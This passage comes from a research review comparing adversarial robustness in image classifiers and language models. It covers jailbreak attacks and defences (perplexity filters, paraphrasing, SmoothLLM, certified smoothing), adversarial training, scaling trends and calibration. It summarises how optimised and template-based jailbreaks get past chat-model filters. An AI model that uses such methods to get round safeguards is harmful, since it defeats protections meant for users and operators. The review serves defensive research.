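Both defences had drawbacks. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. Retokenization lowered Vicuna's score on the same benchmark from 54% to 48% and raised the share of plain harmful requests it answered from 6% to 11%. Vicuna had apparently learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens and refused less reliably when the same words were split into smaller tokens.

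Jain and colleagues also showed that the paraphraser itself can be attacked. Using another chat model as the paraphraser, they found an input that made it return a ten-token attack text word for word. An attacker who knows the paraphraser can therefore attack it first and the target model second. The researchers expected this to be much harder when a company keeps its paraphraser secret.

### Why detection and preprocessing had failed for images

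In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner broke all ten detectors of adversarial images that they examined. Many of the detectors missed adversarial images even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. Carlini and Wagner beat the others by following the gradient of a loss that covered both the classifier and the detector. The detectors relied on differences between natural and adversarial images that their designers thought were intrinsic, but the new attacks produced adversarial images without those differences.

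*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several combined defences, including stacked detectors, were hardly more resistant to attack than their individual parts.

The perplexity filter has the same problem. It detects the gibberish that one kind of search program tends to produce, but a person can write a fluent jailbreak.

Preprocessing failed for a different reason, called gradient masking. Suppose a program cleans up each picture before passing it to the classifier. If the program includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, gradient-based attacks stall and the defence looks strong. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker can't use the gradient to find them.

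Athalye and colleagues found three ways defences made the gradient hard for attackers to use, and a way around each. Some defences contained a step with no gradient or a wrong one, such as a step that cleaned the picture before the model classified it. Because the cleaned picture looked almost the same as the original, the attacker could run the cleaning step but treat it as having changed nothing when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the picture at random, and the attacker could average the gradient over many random draws. In a third group, long chains of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, and the attacker could avoid the chain by rewriting the problem in other variables.

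Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

They also listed signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
- Attackers who can't see the network do better than attackers who can.
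- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss.
- An attack with no size limit still sometimes fails.
- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Researchers began using the list of usual signs of gradient masking as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

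Adaptive evaluation, in which the tester designs an attack for the particular defence, became the standard after these failures, but it is easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one must be tuned to its defence.

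### Did text protect the models, or were the tests weak?

Some of the best evidence about the early text attacks comes from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They first tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, and neither got it to produce toxic text more than 8% of the time. This could mean either that the model was robust or that the methods were too weak to find attacks that worked. To find out which, they built test cases in which a successful attack was known to exist.

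Researchers built puzzles by feeding GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, up to a million token sequences per puzzle and recording which ones made it produce a very unlikely next token. They then tested whether search methods could find any input with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of the puzzles, or 31% when it could adjust ten times as many tokens. Trial and error had already solved every puzzle, so each failure means the method missed a solution that exists.

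Carlini and colleagues predicted that a better search program would defeat text-only chat models. A few months later, Jain and colleagues tested a program that succeeded on 79% of harmful requests to Vicuna, though the task was different. Text-only models therefore seemed robust in early 2023 at least partly because the attacks were weak.

Athalye and colleagues listed signs that suggest a defence in an image model has disrupted the gradient, and text attacks show several of them. Trial and error found inputs that gradient-guided methods missed. Schwinn and colleagues observed that attacks often fail even with no limit on how much they can change the input. People with no access to a model's weights find better attacks than white-box programs do. In language models, these signs can appear without any defence because the tokenizer already disrupts the gradient.

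Discrete text is only partly comparable to gradient masking, however. Someone attacking an image model can ignore a cleaning step during the search, because any image the search produces is a valid input. With text, the attacker can treat tokens as continuous during the search but must convert the result to real tokens at the end. This requirement is inherent in attacking text, so better testing won't remove it, and it gives some protection against attackers who depend on gradients.

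In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) retested perplexity filtering with stronger attacks. Their filter looks up how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of ordinary text, without using a neural network, and blocks a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too unusual. They set the filter to let through 99.9% of normal text and adapted five attacks to it.

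The strongest attack combined a hand-written template with random search and used no gradients. Across ten chat models, it succeeded 89% of the time on average without the filter and 82% with it. The success rate of the gradient-guided program that Jain and colleagues had relied on fell from 28% to 24% with the filter. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that the earlier tests had created a false sense of security. Their filter was much more lenient than the one Jain and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference, but a stricter filter would block more legitimate users.

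Boreiko and colleagues had another reason for counting pairs of tokens to compute perplexity. If a large language model computes it instead, the attacker has to run that model on every attempt. Attacks may then fail because they need too much computation, and Boreiko and colleagues feared that people would mistake these failures for robustness. They called this "obfuscated security", after the obfuscated gradients of the vision literature.

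Their results also let us compare two models that take the same form of input. Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B are the same size and come from the same family, but differ in their later training. That difference had a large effect on how often the weaker, gradient-guided program succeeded, but almost none on the stronger attack. The gradient-guided program succeeded on 70% of requests to Vicuna and 28% of requests to Llama 2, while the stronger attack succeeded on 98% and 96%. The weaker attack's results alone might therefore suggest that Llama 2's training had made it much more robust.

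Newer defences have done no better, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by using adaptive attacks on twelve of them.

The original vision finding carries over in one important respect, since inputs that defeat the model exist and a determined attacker can find them. The fast one-step method of finding them doesn't carry over. Because text is discrete, automatic search takes more computation, which has some value to a company whose attackers have small budgets. Jain and colleagues had allowed that better search programs might bring text closer to vision, and the stronger attacks have since done so. But some of those attacks are stronger because they use human ideas and random search, and they don't make the gradient any more useful.

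### Guarantees for pictures

A defender can avoid the contest with attackers by proving that no attack within the limit can succeed. For pictures, the best-known way to do this is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f, add random noise to many copies of a picture, and return the label that f gives most often:

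g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. If f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g returns the same label for every picture within straight-line distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a top label at 90% and a runner-up at 10%, R is about 0.64, on a scale where each value in the picture runs from 0 to 1.

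The proof relies on the fact that if an attacker shifts the picture by a small amount, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still mostly covers its old position. Cohen and colleagues worked out that, given only the two probabilities, the classifier that would suffer most from the shift is one that divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even that classifier keeps its answer within the distance R, so every other classifier with the same probabilities does too. The guarantee holds regardless of how the network works or how the attacker searches.

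The guarantee covers only fairly small changes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. Within a distance of 3, they could guarantee correct answers for only 12%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%. For comparison, changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 8 steps out of 255 gives a distance of about 12.

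Randomized smoothing is also slow. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that it usually needs tens of thousands of noisy copies per picture, and they cut that number by nearly a factor of ten. Its guarantees also have a small chance of being wrong, because they depend on probabilities that can only be estimated from samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the rate of false guarantees at under 0.1% in typical use, but considers that too high where security is critical. It instead uses a network designed to limit how fast its output can change as its input changes, and scales that approach to billions of parameters.

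### What is lost when the noise becomes edits

Gaussian noise can't be added to discrete tokens, so *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses random typing errors instead. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes some of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority. It works because small changes can break optimised attack text. Changing 10% of the attack text's characters cut its success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

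If altering one copy of the prompt defuses the attack 80% of the time, a vote among ten altered copies defuses it more than 99% of the time. To turn this into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues had to assume that the attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Their guarantee therefore covers only brittle attacks, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any change within the limit. It doesn't cover a fluent request that still works after a few typing errors. The phrase "provable guarantees on attack mitigation" appeared in an early abstract of *SmoothLLM* but not in the abstract of the June 2024 revision.

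Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Attack success fell steeply as they changed more characters but didn't reach zero. In one experiment, the fitted curve gave about 10% after ten changes and levelled off near 4%. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have been changed. A defender has to measure ε on known attacks, so the guarantee offers little assurance against new ones.

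Hiding tokens gives a guarantee closer to the one for pictures. Suppose the defender shows the model only k randomly chosen tokens out of N, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If an attacker has replaced r tokens, the chance that a given copy contains none of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Only copies that contain a replaced token can change their vote, a share of 1 − ρ. The answer is safe if the winning margin is larger than 2(1 − ρ), since each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. This needs no assumption about how brittle the attack is.

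The drawback is that the model sees very little of the prompt in each copy. If it sees half of the tokens or more, a single replaced token appears in at least half of the copies and could in principle overturn even a unanimous vote. If it sees 10 tokens of a 100-token prompt, a unanimous vote is safe against at most six replacements, but the attack text in Jain and colleagues' tests was 20 tokens long.

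Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, built a defence of this kind and trained Llama 3 to handle missing tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the model scored 68% with 70% of tokens visible and 34% with 10% visible. Guessing would score 25%. They recommend the 70% setting and report guarantees for it, but their proof doesn't support those guarantees. The theorem requires a margin above 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ, which no vote can satisfy when 70% of tokens are visible. The low attack success rates they measured don't depend on the theorem, but like any other test results, they need to be tested against adaptive attacks.

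Guarantees have carried over better to text classifiers, which, like image classifiers, assign labels from a fixed list. *RS-Del* (2023) smooths a classifier by randomly deleting parts of its input, and guarantees that a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions won't change the label. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies this type of guarantee to text and shows that some earlier ones were weak. When one older method's protection against deleted words is restated as a number of edits, it covers no edits once the text can be longer than two words.

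Robustness is harder to guarantee for generated text because it has no single label to protect. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with attackers who tamper with training data, but the difficulty it describes applies to other attacks too. Changing one token of an answer changes the probabilities of every token after it. Some of those changes matter, such as a different dose in grams, while others only make the answer open with a different word. A guarantee that the exact text will stay the same is therefore far stricter than necessary. The defences for chat models instead consider only whether the model complied, so their guarantee depends on the person or program that judges compliance.

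They also still need a limit on the attacker, and Rando and colleagues see no meaningful limit to set for a chatbot that accepts any text. *SMSR* (2026) finds one for AI agents that store notes from past conversations and look some of them up before answering. It adapts the token-hiding argument to these notes, and its guarantee holds however a malicious note is worded, as long as the attacker controls no more than a certain number of the notes that the agent might retrieve. A company could plausibly enforce such a limit by restricting how many notes each user can add.

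## Must robustness cost accuracy, and does size help?

Adversarial training changes the network itself, unlike filters and rewording. In vision, it has outlasted most other defences, but it makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. Text encoders such as BERT seemed to show the opposite effect, often becoming more accurate on ordinary text when researchers trained them on altered inputs.

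### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its label, δ is the attacker's change, and S is the set of allowed changes. E means the average over examples.

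The inner step, the maximization, is an attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the limit and took seven small steps along the gradient, pulling any pixel value that had moved by more than 8 out of 255 back to that limit. The outer step, the minimization, is ordinary training on the altered pictures. Each training step changes the network's weights, so the next batch needs a new attack. With seven attack steps for every training step, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

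Nobody can calculate the true maximum for a deep network, so the method depends on the search getting close to it. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around a single picture. It ended at many different altered pictures with similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attackers wouldn't find much worse. A weak search can ruin the defence. Networks trained against large one-step changes learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to attacks with more steps.

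### What robustness costs an image classifier

The largest CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used was right on 95.2% of unaltered pictures after ordinary training. Adversarial training gave 87.3%, and 45.8% under their strongest attack. Tsipras and colleagues varied the attacker's limit on the same dataset, with these results:

| Limit (out of 255) | Ordinary network, under attack | Adversarially trained, unaltered pictures | Adversarially trained, under attack |
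|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The ordinary network got 92.2% of unaltered pictures right, so the loss in accuracy grew from under 3 percentage points to nearly 13 as the limit rose. Filling half of each training batch with unaltered pictures recovered some of this loss. At a limit of 8, it raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%.

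These drops in accuracy are much larger than the drop of under 1% on ImageNet that *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had reported. But the networks in that study gained less robustness, since they didn't become resistant to attacks with many steps.

Tsipras and colleagues explain how robustness can reduce accuracy with an invented task in which the label is either +1 or −1. One feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with means of 0.03 or −0.03. Each has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

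An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 pushes that average to the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that relies only on that feature stays 95% accurate. Resisting the attack therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from 99.9% to 95%.

No cleverer classifier avoids this choice. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error rate is e, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

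accuracy under attack ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. More data wouldn't help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task.

The theorem proves that some tasks force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but not that recognising photographs is one of them. People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even where a better solution exists, networks may still get their last few points of accuracy from fragile features, and would lose those points when adversarial training removes those features. Ilyas and Nakkiran disagreed about such useful but fragile features in 2019.

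Ordinarily trained networks provide some evidence of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. Its fitted curve implies that the change needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is only about a third as large as for one with 60%. The paper suggests that telling similar breeds of dog apart requires sensitivity to fine detail, which an attacker can exploit. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a similar trade-off when the setting changes without any attacker, because accuracy comes partly from shortcuts that work only in the original setting.

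### Text encoders that became more accurate

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, set out to use adversarial training to improve accuracy, and put security aside. They fine-tuned text encoders while altering the embeddings of the words:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ]

X is the list of embeddings for the sentence, f is the encoder and ε limits the total size of the change. Working with embeddings let the researchers use gradients, as in vision, and avoid swapping words, which might change the correct label. To save computation, their method keeps the gradients for the weights that each step of the attack already produces and averages them into one update.

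On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the overall score of a small BERT model rose from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble built on RoBERTa, a stronger encoder of the same type, rose from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are modest, but based on the vision findings, the scores should have fallen. Zhu and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the method into pretraining. Their system, ALUM, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

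loss = L(f(x), y) + α · max over δ of L(f(x + δ), f(x))

The penalty compares the model's output on altered embeddings with its output on unaltered ones, so it doesn't use the label. This suits BERT's pretraining task of filling in hidden words, where several words may fit equally well and the one labeled correct is partly due to chance.

Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT for a million steps and switched the penalty on halfway. Its score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, rose from 88.5 to 90.8. Because the penalty makes each step slower, they also trained an ordinary BERT for about the same total time, and it scored 89.6. So roughly half of the gain could have come from longer training. The evidence from RoBERTa is cleaner because further ordinary pretraining didn't improve the model, while pretraining with the penalty raised its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence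 follows from another, from 90.2% to 90.9%.

### Were the two fields measuring the same thing?

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against attacks designed for those networks, under the same limit as in training. Zhu and colleagues measured how much slight changes to the embeddings could raise the loss, but someone typing into a chatbot or a search box can't make such changes. Liu and colleagues used sets of difficult questions that people or programs had written to fool earlier models. On one of these sets, ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. This large gain could come simply from understanding text better, and it doesn't show how well RoBERTa would withstand attacks designed for it.

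Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared both kinds of training using the same tests. They trained BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, then attacked it with four programs that replace words. For two datasets, the table gives accuracy on unaltered reviews and the attacks' average success rate, which is lower for more robust models. The word-replacement row covers three training methods.

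| Training | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attack success | MR accuracy | MR attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 64% | 85.3% | 62% |
| With altered embeddings | 93.8% | 66% | 86.6% | 61% |
| With replaced words | 92.6–92.7% | 49–60% | 83.6–84.6% | 56–57% |
| With back-translated reviews | 93.4% | 42% | 85.0% | 57% |

Training language models with altered embeddings raised their accuracy but left them about as easy to attack as before. Training them with replaced words made them more robust but less accurate, as in vision. Accuracy fell more on unfamiliar text. Models trained on MR reviews with replaced words scored between 80% and 84% on Yelp reviews, compared with 87% after ordinary training.

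The two fields were therefore mostly measuring different things. When text researchers trained models against the kind of change an attacker can make, the loss of accuracy reappeared. Zhu and colleagues had called their embedding attacker strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit produces. This is true only if the attacker's limit is large enough to include the changes that text edits produce. Altinisik and colleagues limited the change to 0.003, but replacing a word moves its embedding much further.

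Vision networks also sometimes gain accuracy when they are trained against attacks that make only small changes to the image. In experiments on handwritten digits by Tsipras and colleagues, training against the smallest changes raised accuracy from 99.31% to 99.36% or 99.41%, depending on how they measured the size of a change. Training against larger changes lowered it. Some of the apparent difference between images and text may therefore come from the size of the changes.

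Back-translation casts some doubt on the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy. This method translates reviews into another language and back, then trains the model on the results, without using any attacks. On the long IMDB reviews, it improved robustness more than any of the adversarial methods did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues think long reviews let the translator vary the wording more while keeping the meaning. However, the attacks still succeeded 42% of the time, and none of them was designed to defeat this defence.

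### Why did accuracy rise?

Liu and colleagues suspected that pretraining on unlabelled data could resolve the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Most vision studies of this conflict had used only labelled images, and some of the studies that reduced it had added unlabelled ones. But Altinisik and colleagues used the same pretrained BERT throughout, and it lost accuracy whenever they trained it on text with replaced words. Pretraining may therefore reduce the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't prevent it.

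They also suggested, but did not test, that small changes to embeddings stay closer to real data than changes to pixels do. This is plausible for very small changes, although an altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing words lowered accuracy even though the replacements were real text, so using valid tokens isn't enough to preserve accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in meaning. If a replacement turns a positive review into a lukewarm one, the model still has to learn it as positive. If they are right, some of the lost accuracy comes from wrong labels rather than from a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

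Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, credited the gains to text being discrete and tried to reproduce them in vision. One network divides a picture into patches and replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which acts as a visual vocabulary. A second network turns the entries back into a picture. They nudged each picture along the gradient before this conversion, so that some patches would map to different entries, and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures.

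The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, rose from 76.1% to 76.5% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and from 12% to 31% under a one-step attack. A vision transformer gained more on ordinary pictures, from 79.9% to 81.5%, but less under attack, from 44% to 52%. Both models also did better on sketches and on pictures with unusual textures.

Images can therefore show the same "reversal" as text. The robustness result is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a one-step attack, which is a mild test. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 56% accurate against a one-step attack and 46% accurate against a twenty-step attack. Mao and colleagues also report gains against other attacks that limit how much an image can change, but they don't train against the worst case within such a limit.

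Discreteness is an odd explanation for the text results in any case, because Zhu and Liu got their gains from continuous changes to embeddings, and the discrete changes that Altinisik and colleagues tried caused the damage. Mao and colleagues offer a better explanation for their own experiment, that the codebook keeps altered pictures realistic. They compared the averages and variances inside a network when it processed clean and altered pictures. With the codebook, the correlations between the two sets were mostly around 0.95, a closer match than in standard adversarial training.

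Dataset size probably matters too, as it did for Tsipras and colleagues, because adversarial training works like extra data when labelled examples are scarce, and fine-tuning datasets are often small. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, adversarial training raised RoBERTa's score from 68.0 to 71.1 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task with 8,500 training examples, but only from 90.2 to 90.6 on MNLI, which has 393,000. The pattern has exceptions, since BERT's scores fell by about a point on a task with just 3,700 examples. A direct test would be to train one encoder on larger and larger parts of the same dataset and see whether the gain turns into a loss, as it did for images.

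### In an assistant, the cost is refusing too much

Adversarial training of an image classifier uses the same labels as ordinary training, so the network still has to tell the categories apart. But an assistant under attack should respond to every harmful request in much the same way, by refusing, and a model can learn this most easily by refusing everything. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse in vision when very small networks trained against strong attacks gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the task well without an attacker.

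Jain and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only on harmful requests paired with refusals soon refused harmless requests too. They therefore mixed harmful requests into ordinary instructions, at a rate of one in five. They took these requests from a collection that people had written to provoke bad answers, because generating new optimised attacks during training would have taken too long.

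The method gave almost no protection and slightly lowered the score for ordinary answers. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and 96% of those with optimised attack text. Adding the harmful examples from the beginning changed these figures to 94% and 96%, while adding them in a further 500 steps of training changed them to 89% and 95%. The score for ordinary answers fell from 48.5% to 45.0% in the first case and to 47.4% in the second.

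They also tried pushing the model both towards refusals and away from harmful answers. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they made harmful examples rarer, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt.

In this experiment, examples written by people didn't protect the model from text generated by a search program. It provides little evidence about adversarial training in the strict sense, because it left out the inner step of the formula, an attack on the current model.

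Altering the numbers inside the network would make the inner step computationally practical again, for the same reason that Zhu and Liu altered embeddings. Casper and colleagues and Xhonneux and colleagues both proposed such methods for language models in 2024. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods find useful training examples with less computation than a search over tokens. But the film-review experiments showed that a model can resist small internal changes and still be misled by a replaced word. The internal changes therefore have to be large enough to cover the effects of real token changes, and only attacks with real tokens can show whether they are.

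### Does a bigger model resist attack better?

Size helps vision networks that train against attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks reached a lower loss on altered pictures, and argued that robust classification needs a more complicated boundary between categories. A simple boundary may separate the training pictures but cut through the small region of allowed changes around a picture. Howe and colleagues list later vision studies in which deeper networks, wider networks and more unlabelled pretraining data all improved robustness. They also cite two studies that measured how robustness grows with computation and concluded that scale alone won't solve the problem.

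Howe and colleagues ran the same experiment on language models of widely different sizes. They used ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is older and less capable, but its models share an architecture and training data, so size is nearly the only difference between them.

Most tests were classification tasks, such as spotting spam or judging film reviews, so success for the attacker was clearly defined as turning a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacks added a short piece of text to the input without changing the original words. The researchers checked that the correct label stayed the same.

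Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the main attack fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were just as mixed.

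Larger Qwen2.5 assistants consistently resisted attacks on their refusals better than smaller ones. These models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it. Their adversarial training experiments fit this explanation, so the protection may come from size and training together.

In those experiments, each round of training attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more computation in total, because each round required more.

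Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, although the attacks used real tokens. The argument from fragile features suggests a likely reason. In the task Tsipras and colleagues invented, robustness reduces accuracy because the attacker can reverse features that the classifier needs. An attacker who only adds text at the end can't change the useful words, so a model can learn to ignore the added text without losing accuracy.

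If so, the models lost little accuracy partly because their robustness was narrow. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack text from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Training against random tokens also gave little protection from the gradient-guided attack, though training against the gradient-guided attack protected models from a weaker search program that was absent from their training.

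### Which side gains more from computation?

Attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. They then worked out how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender trains for longer. On a graph where both axes are logarithmic, the relation is roughly a straight line:

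attack computation needed ∝ (training computation)ˢ

If s were 1, doubling the defender's compute would double the compute an attacker needs. But s was below 1 for every model size tested. With s at 0.5, for instance, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the amount the attacker needs. So attackers have the advantage at any fixed model size, and a bigger one when they use a type of attack that the defender didn't train against.

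However, as model size increased, the whole line moved in the defender's favour, so the same amount of adversarial training forced the attacker to use more computation. If this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues also think that training methods that need less computation, such as those that alter internal activations, could raise s itself.

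The forecast depends on a trend in small classifiers, illustrated with spam detection, continuing well beyond the sizes tested. It also leaves out attackers who think of a new way to phrase a request instead of searching for one. But a company pays for adversarial training once, while the attacks in this study needed a separate search for each input. Comparing the two costs directly therefore makes the defender's position look worse than it is when there are many inputs to protect.

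### Longer reasoning at answer time

A company can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computation. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggesting that this can reliably improve robustness. Image classifiers of the 2010s had no real equivalent, since they did a fixed amount of arithmetic for each picture.

Longer reasoning needn't reduce ordinary accuracy, as adversarial training can, but every user waits longer and the company pays more for each answer, including answers to harmless requests. Each of the attacker's attempts also takes more computation. A test that fixes the attacker's total computation would therefore allow fewer attempts, and the model might seem robust when an attacker with more computation could still succeed. Measuring successes per attempt as well as per unit of computation would separate the model's resistance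 to each attempt from the effect of allowing fewer attempts.

Extra tokens can help the attacker too. Anil and colleagues (2024) filled a model's long input with examples of bad behaviour. The attack worked better with more examples, and often worked better on larger models. Howe and colleagues note that nobody had yet established whether the additional examples were responsible or whether models that accept long inputs are easier to attack in general.

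## Are larger networks overconfident?

Larger networks often withstand attacks better, but in 2017 they also seemed more overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that as image classifiers grew, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by more. This matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check. If a hospital shows doctors only the scans that a classifier is unsure about, the doctors won't see the mistakes it made with 99% confidence.

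### Expected calibration error

A single answer is either right or wrong, so measuring calibration takes many answers. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

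| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 84% | 11 points | 5.5 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 11 percentage points. This model is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals its average confidence (81%) minus its overall accuracy (70%). Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE of such a model can't exceed its error rate, which is 30% here. A model that makes few mistakes will therefore have a low ECE even if its confidence is always 100%.

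### What Guo and colleagues found

Guo and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-100. They varied the depth of a ResNet, a standard convolutional design, at a fixed width, and then varied its width at a fixed depth of 14 layers. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width. Batch normalisation made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer network, even beyond the point where accuracy peaked. The researchers didn't claim that any of these factors caused the overconfidence.

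One training run suggests how overconfidence arises. After 250 passes over the training pictures, the researchers cut the learning rate, and the error and loss on test pictures dropped immediately. The loss then rose again, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was getting more answers right even as its probabilities became less reliable, so anyone who cared only about accuracy had a good reason to keep training.

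Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Dividing scores of 4, 2 and 0 by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the top label's probability falls from 87% to 67%. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't change the network's weights.

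| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
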